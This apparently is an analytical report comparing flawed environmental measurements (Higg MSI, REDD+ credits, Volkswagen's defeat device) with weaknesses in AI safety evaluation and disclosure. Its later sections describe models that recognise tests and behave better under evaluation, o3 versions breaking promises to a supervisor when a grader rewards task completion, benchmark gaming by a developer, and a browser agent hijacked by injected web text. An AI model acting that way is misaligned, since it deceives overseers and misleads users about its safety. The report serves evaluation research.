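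KPMG's *Technical review of the Higg MSI and Higg PM tools* (2023) gathered the opinions of ten experts, nine of them independent of the coalition. Most recommended using the materials index only in combination with the coalition's product tool, which follows a garment from raw material to disposal. According to texfash's *Panel Suggests Integrating Higg MSI with Higg PM, Wants Warning Labels*, some thought the lack of a good functional unit could lead to wrong decisions. A kilogram of fabric that lasts one year does not provide the same service as a kilogram that lasts three. Some experts could not work out how the tools allocated impacts between co-products, and most wanted to drop a score normalised to the volumes of materials the industry used in 2016. The review excluded consumer claims, so it did not settle the question the Norwegian case raised.

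The decision is also limited to marketing aimed at consumers. Companies may still use the same data to choose fabrics, and the OsloMet researchers argue that this could do more harm, because those choices determine what shoppers can buy. The coalition has argued that imperfect data are better than none. Tonje Drevland, who handled the case for the authority, answered that "wrong information is worse than no information". An average is a useful guide to choosing between two fabrics if the fabrics differ more from each other than one farm or factory differs from the next. Otherwise, relying on the average will often lead a company to the worse supplier.

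### Carbon credits and the forest that was not in danger

Each carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Independent auditors check credits before anyone can sell them, but most of the credits that researchers have examined did not represent a full tonne. Most of the credit projects that protect tropical forests belong to a scheme called REDD+. The developer predicts how much forest would disappear without the project, typically by extending the past decade's losses in a similar area, and receives credits for the difference between that prediction and the loss measured by satellite.

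Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 200 hectares a year without protection, and with the project it loses 50. The project earns credits for 150 hectares. But if comparable unprotected forests lost only 60 hectares, the project saved 10, and 14 out of every 15 credits represent no forest saved. The satellite measurement of the loss is correct, but the baseline, the estimate of what would have happened without the project, is wrong.

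West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, replaced the predicted baselines with observed ones for 26 project sites in Southeast Asia, Africa and South America. They compared each site with a "synthetic control", a blend of unprotected areas similar to it in size, threat of deforestation and other respects. They could compare credits for 18 of the projects, and the developers' estimates would have allowed these projects to claim about 89 million credits. According to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), only 6.1% of these credits matched real reductions, and 68% came from projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation.

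Verra, the organisation that certified the projects, objected that the controls were based on too few characteristics and included areas under no serious threat. The objection has some merit, because the result of every such study depends on its choice of comparison. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) found 26 forest projects that two research teams had assessed separately. One team's estimates implied that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other's 18.5%, and their results for individual projects correlated only moderately (0.4). The figure for a single project is therefore not very reliable. But both teams found heavy overcounting, as did *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 52 projects in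 12 countries. Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* reports the result of that analysis as 13.2%.

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 carbon-credit projects, including some outside forestry. They estimated that less than 16% of the 972 million credits issued to these types of project represented real emission reductions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | A reason for the gap |
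|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | None detected | Investors would probably have built the turbines anyway |
| Improved forest management, United States | None detected | Owners enrolled forests that they already logged less than the regional average |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Surveys overstated how much people used the new stoves |
| Destroying the gas SF6 | 16% | Some plants made more waste gas once destroying it earned credits |
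| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Developers predicted too much deforestation |
| Destroying the gas HFC-23 | 68% | As with SF6, some plants made more waste gas |

These projects account for about a fifth of all credits issued, and the researchers could include only project types that someone had studied rigorously. They also counted "no statistically significant reduction" as zero, which may somewhat understate the reductions from wind power and American forests. But the errors are far too large for these limitations to explain.

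The auditors may have been careful. They checked whether each project followed the approved method, which let developers choose the reference area and the model. Developers earn more when they predict a worse outcome without the project. Direct measurement leaves less room for such choices. Among the cookstove methods, the one that meters fuel or stove use carried the lowest risk of overcounting. In a randomised trial in India, 40% of the households given an efficient stove also kept using the old one, and the group as a whole did not burn significantly less wood.

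A project can protect forest and still issue too many carbon credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2025), by Tom Swinfield and colleagues, combined six evaluations of 44 forest projects and found that they had claimed 10.7 times more avoided deforestation than the evidence justified. Yet four in five had protected forest, as the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* points out, and nine projects that issued especially many credits caused much of the excess. A company that bought credits from a project that protected forest could truthfully say it had helped to do so, but not that its flights were therefore carbon neutral.

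### Rules that narrow the choices

Comparisons between products mean little when each seller picks the unit, boundary and allocation method. *Beef-on-Dairy Crossbreeding*, a review of cattle farming, notes that a difference in any one of them "can reverse the ranking". Product category rules address this by setting all three for a whole group of products. Flooring manufacturers must then report per square metre over the same number of years, and dairies must divide their emissions with the same formula.

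The European Commission's Product Environmental Footprint (PEF) method applies the same idea across the EU. It prescribes 16 kinds of environmental impact to measure, adds rules for particular product categories, and combines the results into a single weighted score, in which climate change counts for about a fifth. Most of the experts in KPMG's review wanted the Higg tools to adopt PEF's impact categories. Most also favoured its guidelines for interpreting results, provided the quality of PEF's data improved.

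Critics doubt that the Product Environmental Footprint (PEF) will improve enough. According to OsloMet, industry dominated the body that drafted the PEF rules for clothing, and members of the Sustainable Apparel Coalition held a majority of the votes, for which they paid substantial sums. Much of the data came from the same studies as the Higg MSI. Twelve organisations objected to using PEF alone as the basis for green claims about clothes. PEF also omits the harm from microplastics, which there is no accepted way to calculate yet, and this favours polyester over cotton or wool.

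Shared rules make results comparable, but if a rule is wrong, every result is wrong in the same direction. The error matters little to someone choosing between two cartons of milk, because it affects both, but it matters much more in a choice between polyester and wool. The OsloMet researchers add that a consumer authority can challenge a company's own figures more easily than figures from an official EU method.

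### Units and denominators in AI safety results

A failure rate for an AI model needs a unit, such as failures per attempt or per user. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one. A model can therefore refuse 99% of dangerous requests and still probably give a dangerous answer to a persistent user.

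The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent. If a model always fails on one question in a hundred and never on the others, repeating a question it handles safely will never produce a failure. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than 63%. Developers can avoid the assumption by measuring success over many attempts instead of calculating it.

Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports a 1.0% chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on one test of hidden hostile instructions. Assuming the attempts are independent, the same performance could be reported as about 0.07% per attempt or 6.5% over 100 attempts. The card also gives a rate of less than 0.01% for circumventing restrictions, but that rate is per output. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, may produce 200 outputs on one job. At 0.01% per output, up to 2% of such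 jobs would contain a violation.

The denominator can mislead as much as the unit. In late 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing a "hallucination rate" that counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share on which it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know. Two invented models, each given 100 questions, show the effect:

| | Model A | Model B |
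|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 12 |
| Declined to answer | 4 | 48 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 6% | 12% |
| Wrong answers among those given | 6% | 23% |

Model A has three times the hallucination rate of model B but states half as many falsehoods. The rate is a sensible measure of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. It does not measure how often the model will give users false information, although many people would assume from the name that it does.

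Like carbon credits, claims about uplift need a baseline, which in this case is what people would have achieved without the model. A trial that randomly assigns volunteers to work with or without the model measures this baseline instead of predicting it, and so avoids the main weakness of the forest projects. But the testers still choose the volunteers and the tools that the comparison group may use.

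### How hard the testers tried

A test of a dangerous ability gives a lower limit, since the model may do better with more help. Efforts to draw out a model's best performance, which testers call elicitation, can include better instructions, access to software tools, repeated attempts and extra training on similar tasks. The effect can be large. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University tested GPT-4 Turbo on real faults in software projects. The model fixed 1.3% of them when it had to write each repair from a selection of retrieved files, and 12.5% when it could search the files, edit them and run tests.

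Weak elicitation makes the seller look worse when the claim is an ordinary product claim, so the seller has a reason to correct it, but it makes the seller look better when the claim is that a model is too weak to help build a weapon. A statement that a model "scored below the threshold" therefore means little without an account of the tools, attempts and training that the testers used. Tests of safeguards likewise need an account of the attacker's effort, as the results from the stronger automated attacker in Anthropic's September card showed.

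### Whether a safety benchmark measures safety

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. Ren and colleagues asked in 2024 whether benchmarks presented as safety tests measured anything that general progress in AI capabilities would not improve anyway. They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the capability score across dozens of language models.

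Scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with model capability. For TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, so a developer could expect a better truthfulness score just by building a larger model. Resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards was only weakly related to capability, and more capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

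The way a benchmark was scored could also determine whether its results tracked capability. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also depends on how often the model is right. Lower Brier scores are better, and they fell almost in step as capability rose. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy showed little link to capability.

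A high correlation undermines the claim that a developer's safety work produced a better benchmark score, much as a wind farm that investors would have built anyway cannot justify a carbon credit. The benchmark is still useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whatever the cause. The exact figures come from 2024 models and may not hold for current ones, which developers train differently.

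In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see whether each one measured what it claimed to measure. About half of the benchmarks for abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness lacked a clear, agreed definition of the quality. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many published rankings may reflect chance.

### Common rules for AI measurements

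To address this problem, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 28 criteria for how developers should describe tests of chemical and biological abilities, and examples of good reporting. The six groups of criteria cover the test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and scoring, the elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. A report that met the criteria would let readers see most of the choices described above. Developers can use the list while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to judge one, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) did with three reports from spring 2025.

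STREAM leaves these choices to developers, however. One developer can allow a model a single attempt and another can allow a hundred, and both can meet the standard if they disclose it, but their results would not be comparable. STREAM also does not set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise it as testing methods mature.

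MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of computer hardware and AI, comes closer to a product category rule. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, gives every model the same kinds of prompts, covering 12 hazards that include violent crime, self-harm and hate speech. MLCommons keeps the scored prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them, and uses the same automated graders for every model. It then awards one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

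The grades rely on some of the same choices that caused trouble in LCA. A "Good" model produces roughly as many unsafe replies as a reference built from smaller, openly available models. This is a form of normalisation, and it becomes outdated as the Higg score did, because a grade measured against the models of 2024 gets easier to earn as the field improves. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, at less than 0.1% unsafe replies. Combining hazards also hides differences between them. If all 12 hazards count equally, a model that fails 12% of the self-harm prompts and no others has an average failure rate of 1%.

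The original benchmark also sends each prompt in a separate conversation, without any attempt to defeat the safeguards. MLCommons published a first version of a separate test for such attacks in October 2025. Neither test measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would evade human oversight while working as an agent. For those risks, each developer still chooses its own unit, baseline and level of effort.

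## Test results that do not describe the product people use

A test can use the right unit and a fair baseline and still mislead when the product tested differs from the one people use. Makers sometimes prepare a special sample for the test, or tune an ordinary product to a test whose contents they know. Some products detect the test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

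### How Volkswagen's cars passed

American regulators limit new cars' emissions of nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that causes smog and harms the lungs. The test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds, which in the main American test lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. The test conditions are public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that this also allows a manufacturer to program a car for those conditions.

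Volkswagen's engine computer compared the time and distance of each trip with those of known tests. It ran the emission controls in full while they matched, and otherwise chose settings that let more nitrogen oxides through. Running the controls in full wore out the filter faster, because recirculating exhaust gas through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter could last only 50,000 miles, although the car had to meet a standard of 120,000.

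The evidence against Volkswagen came from a small road study. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars with portable equipment, for about $69,000 according to the team's slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on five Californian routes, and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly met the limit, except on a hilly rural route.

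The two worst cars emitted about half the limit or less on the rollers of California's test laboratory. Cold engines could not explain their higher emissions on the road, since the road tests started with warm ones. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, later confirmed that both high emitters were Volkswagens.

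The road study measured the gap but could not identify its cause. When regulators pursued the question, Volkswagen at first denied using a cheating device, while it continued to refine the software. A version from December 2014, when California was already investigating, also checked the steering wheel. In September 2015 the company admitted installing the software in nearly half a million American cars, as Yacobucci (2015) reported for the Congressional Research Service. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving.

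### What regulators changed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told all carmakers that it would add tests to look for such software. In the European Union, carmakers must now pass a road test before they can sell a new model. Since 2016 they have also had to declare any function that reduces or switches off emission controls, according to *Manipulating vehicle emissions*, a publication of the Commission's research centre. From 2017, new models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in this road test, and from 2020 up to 1.43 times. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered.

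Investigators also learned to vary the laboratory test. ICCT (2019) describes a procedure that compares a car's results on the road and on laboratory rollers, then changes conditions such as the temperature, the length of the test and the preparation of the car. Small changes in these conditions should affect emissions only slightly, but in two cars that the ICCT examined, emissions rose sharply after slight changes in temperature. This suggested that the software treated test conditions as a special case.

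### Gaps that need no secret software

Volkswagen was an extreme case of a common problem. In a 2017 study of 11 major markets, ICCT researchers and colleagues found that diesel cars and vans certified in laboratory tests emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit in real use. *Dieselgate continues*, a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment, concluded from official investigations that most manufacturers turned emission controls down outside the test's temperature range. European law allowed this where it protected the engine, so manufacturers could argue that their software was legal. It is hard to distinguish a control designed around the test from one designed to cheat it.

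Ordinary tuning for a test can put official fuel consumption well below what drivers get on the road. The council estimated that new European cars emitted 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Carmakers could legally choose the lightest version of a model, charge its battery beforehand and test at the most favourable permitted temperature. The EU began replacing the test in 2017, but fuel meters in cars registered in 2021 showed that petrol and diesel models still used about 20% more fuel than the official figure. Plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times their official figure, largely because drivers charged them less often than was assumed in the test.

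Refrigerators had a similar problem. *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO that mainly examined how products got the label, cites findings by Consumer Reports and an American government inspector that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. In 2008 LG and the Department of Energy agreed on how to test certain LG refrigerators, then went to court over whether each side was keeping to the agreement. A refrigerator that saves energy whenever its doors stay shut is useful, but a test with the doors shut throughout will overstate how much energy that feature saves at home.

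### The Llama 4 that people could not download

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 language models and reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. On this public leaderboard, now called Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, and scores are calculated from the votes, allowing for the strength of each opponent. The experimental version ranked second, but developers could download only a different version. The Decoder (2025) reported that this other version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, though many of the models had similar scores.

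The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But according to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

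Choosing the best of several entries can inflate a score even if the developer releases the model that earned it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Developers could see all their scores and publish only the best. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

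Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error. That is true, but a developer that picks the highest of many scores benefits from this kind of error. With a margin of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

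More votes reduce the problem. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes came in. A simulation by Singh and colleagues produced much larger gains, but they depended on an assumption about how much variants differ. The paper also reports these gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's estimate is more convincing as a measure of the effect of luck alone. It leaves out the advantage of finding a variant that voters actually prefer, which LMArena considers a legitimate use of testing.

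Arena's April 2026 leaderboard rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, address the Llama 4 dispute. A developer that wants a score published at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. It also marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Developers may still test several variants privately.

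### Tuning a model to a known test

Many benchmarks' questions and answers are on public websites, where developers collect much of their training data. If the answers end up in that data, which researchers call contamination, a model can recall them without being able to solve similar problems. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match those in a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models lost little, so contamination explained only part of some high scores.

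A developer can also tune a model to the style of a test without having the exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the leaderboard. The version trained without leaderboard data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. The version trained on 70% leaderboard data won 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The experiment shows that a score can double without a comparable improvement elsewhere. As LMArena objected, however, ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard itself.

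Safety training can go wrong in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The developer wants the model to learn the intended behaviour, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards that behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows what it believes a grader rewards or what it believes company leaders want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other's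 described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished at any cost. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
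| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was thus far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. A second honesty test, on falsifying records, gave a similar result. In tests of neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Results changed little in tests of conflicts between users and company leaders. These versions had no safety training and were not the released product, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used.

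### Models that recognise a test

A model that works out what a grader wants may also work out that it is being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts from two versions of o3, on tests designed to provoke such reasoning. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected unspoken awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

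These rates come from different tests and measure different things, so they do not show which model recognises tests most often. They also miss cases, since the two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, more often than they mentioned it. But a model can also remark that a scenario looks artificial without changing its behaviour.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the reported results can be badly wrong. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 4% of jobs, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 2.8%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.4%. The model looks safer, although only its ability to spot tests has improved. Anthropic examined this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests. The model then misbehaved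 more often in some tests.

A developer therefore needs to know how often the model recognised the test, and whether that affected the result, before relying on a good score. Asking the model directly helps little. When Højmark and colleagues openly stated the conflict between grader and user in the instructions, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and chose what the user wanted.

### Intent, and a definition that does without it

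According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen's engineers decided to cheat on emissions tests when they could not design an engine that both met the limit and attracted enough American customers. The company later paid $4.3 billion in American penalties. Accounts differ on who wrote the software, but in both, people wrote it to recognise a test. Prosecutors say Volkswagen engineers designed it, while Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch created it and Volkswagen enabled it.

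In a language model, the same behaviour can emerge without anyone writing or wanting it, because training rewards whatever scores well. The developer is then harder to blame for the behaviour, but can still be blamed for publishing a score that it has reason to think the behaviour inflated. The behaviour is also harder to find in a language model than in engine software. Contag and colleagues ran an automated search of 926 versions of engine software and found a potential cheating device in 406. A language model has no equivalent block of code to find, and tools that read its internal activity are less reliable than a code search.

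American law defines a defeat device by its effect, as anything that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as starting the engine. A comparable rule for AI could apply when a model's safeguards work less well in ordinary use than in the test, without requiring proof that anyone planned the difference.

### Which repairs carry over

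Outside testers can buy AI products on the open market more easily than cars. For a few dollars, a tester can open an ordinary account and use the same model as other customers. Testing this way would have exposed the Llama 4 discrepancy on the first day. The tester still needs to test the right product, since a chat application may add instructions and filters that a developer using the model directly does not get. An ordinary account gives no access to models that a company uses only internally.

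Unannounced and varied tests, like AILuminate's secret prompts, help prevent developers from tuning a model to the test, but they work less well at preventing the model from recognizing that it is being tested. A car tested on a public road is in normal use, whereas an invented scenario may contain details that reveal it as a test, even if the prompts are secret. Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic or draw them from real work, but they cannot safely let a model attempt a real attack to see whether it would.

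The remaining option is to monitor products in use. For cars, this need not depend on the manufacturer, because roadside sensors can measure the exhaust of passing cars. ICCT (2020) lists undiscovered defeat devices and unreported defects among the problems this data could reveal. The nearest equivalent for AI is the developer's own record of what its model does, such as the internal monitoring behind Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01%. Outsiders cannot collect this data themselves, because the conversations are private. They would need a sample with personal details removed, or an auditor whom both the company and its users trust to read the conversations.

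Frequent updates make all of these repairs harder. A car's design usually stays the same for years, so testing a few cars provides information about hundreds of thousands of others. A developer can change a model, its instructions or its filters overnight and keep the same product name. If a thorough evaluation takes six weeks and the developer updates the product every eight, the results describe the current version for only two of those eight weeks. Testers need a dated version number for every result, and access to that version for long enough to repeat the test. Arena requires 30 days of access. The EU requires carmakers to declare changes to emission controls. Developers could similarly declare each change that affects safeguards, and repeat at least a short set of tests before customers receive it.

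## What safety reports disclose and leave out

A seller who has tested the right product fairly still decides which results to publish. A paper company can print "from sustainably harvested forests" on its copy paper and leave out the energy, water and chemicals its mill uses. If the mill does more damage than the logging, the claim may be true but still mislead a shopper who reads it as a judgment of the paper's overall environmental impact. *The Six Sins of Greenwashing* (2007), a survey by the Canadian environmental marketing firm TerraChoice, named this fault the "hidden trade-off".

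TerraChoice's staff recorded 1,753 environmental claims on 1,018 products in six large stores. They judged that 57% of the claims involved a hidden trade-off, 26% lacked accessible proof, 11% were vague and fewer than 1% were false. The firm later repeated the survey with more products. TerraChoice's *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010) reports that hidden trade-offs fell from 71.3% of products in 2009 to 27.4% in 2010, partly because the firm had changed how it defined and applied the category. Lack of proof was now far more common, at 70.1%.

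These percentages are weak evidence. TerraChoice sold a service checking environmental claims, and in its 2007 report it advised shoppers to look for EcoLogo, a label it ran itself. In Trellis' *Is TerraChoice Greenwashing?*, Joel Makower objected that the 2010 report failed its own test for proof because the firm had published no supporting data, named no products and had no outsider check its findings. TerraChoice's president replied that naming products would encourage a witch hunt. The criteria were also so strict that a label truthfully stating a paper's recycled content could fail for leaving out the mill's emissions, so the finding that over 95% of "green" products were greenwashed does not mean that 95% of sellers set out to mislead.

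The hidden trade-off is still a useful idea because it describes a fault that fact-checking cannot catch. A developer could truthfully report that its model refuses 99% of dangerous questions and leave out how often the model deletes a customer's files without permission. To find such omissions, researchers have to compare the document with a list of what it should contain.

### Which sections developers fill in

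*What's documented in AI?* used software to detect the standard sections in 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. The software found test results in only 26.9% of the completed evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, nine in ten limitations sections included a disclaimer, but only about three in ten discussed faults in the model. A disclaimer such as "not intended for production" may protect the developer, but users can't learn from it when the model will fail.

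As part of the study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each, so writing time does not explain the gaps. Running the missing tests would have taken much longer, and many developers had probably never run them. A tool automatically wrote most of the few environmental sections; 542 of the 639 matched the template of one software family.

These figures are four years old and include many hobby projects. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) used a smaller and more careful sample. It drew on 26 AI ethics guidelines to list 43 items that a model's documentation should explain, then checked three documentation templates and ten model cards for them. Five of the cards had been singled out as good examples in earlier studies, and together they covered 13 of the 43 items. The other five, for models then popular on Hugging Face,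 covered 11.

None of the templates or cards gave certification information, and only one card reported an audit. But ten cards are too few to support a percentage, and none was a system card for a leading chatbot.

The largest developers write far more. In 2025, researchers chose three reports that they considered among the most detailed available, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of the test material and on the exact conditions the developer had used to try to get the model's best performance.

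### Whether companies are disclosing less

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure about their main model, from the sources of its training data to its effects after release. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

Changes in method explain part of this rise and fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, which led the companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 they revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which warns readers to keep the new criteria in mind. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI also scored 2 to 37 points lower than the year before.

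AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and no change in the scoring can account for that. The index therefore shows that some companies disclosed less than before, but nobody can measure the decline as precisely as the 17-point drop suggests.

A high score means that a company disclosed a lot, not that its model is safe. IBM scored 95 partly by disclosing six items that no other company did. Scores also partly reflect cooperation, because companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better than the six, including Anthropic, for which the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

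Much as in the STREAM comparison, companies tend to publish safety test results but seldom give enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot rule out that a model had seen the answers.

### Agents with certificates but no safety results

The gaps are wider for AI agents, such as those that book travel or update a sales database. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items.

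The companies' disclosures look much like a hidden trade-off. All but five of the 30 agents had a documented compliance standard, such as a data security certificate, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. A security certificate can be accurate without showing whether the agent will follow a malicious instruction hidden in an email. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, names a security firm that tried to break into its system, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

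Nearly all of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish system cards for those models. These cards don't fully account for an agent's behaviour, which also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Only four of the agents had their own system cards. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries out tasks without stopping for approval. In 2025 security researchers showed that it could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. Perplexity has published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety test results for Comet itself.

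The researchers call the selective disclosure a weaker form of "safety-washing". However, they did not test any agents, and a company may have run tests that it never published. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

Economic theory suggests that this silence should not last if buyers know that the seller has the information and can trust it once disclosed. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers will then assume the worst of any seller who stays silent. The best sellers therefore disclose, then the next best, until only the worst have reason to stay silent. But a company choosing an agent usually doesn't know whether the developer ran a safety test or whether a published result is right.

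### Late and missing reports

In 2025, three leading developers released models without publishing a safety report at the same time.

| Model | Release | Report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short model card on 16 April, with more detail later | The first release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card; some results on a web page in May | It was "not a frontier model" |
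| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card dated 20 August | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's explanation to TechCrunch is less convincing because the company offered the model free to the public within days of its release, and users face the same risks whatever the company calls the release. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge, which the company denied.

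OpenAI argued more convincingly that GPT-4.1 did not need a safety report, because it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less capable than o3, which already had a system card. A weaker model is less likely to help someone build a weapon, but it may still be worse at refusing harmful requests. The argument is therefore a better reason for a shorter report than for no report.

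xAI's adviser, Dan Hendrycks, answered critics by saying that the tests existed, but for six weeks readers could not see the results. A delay like this matters more for AI than for most products, because a model can gain millions of users in its first weeks and may have a successor within months.

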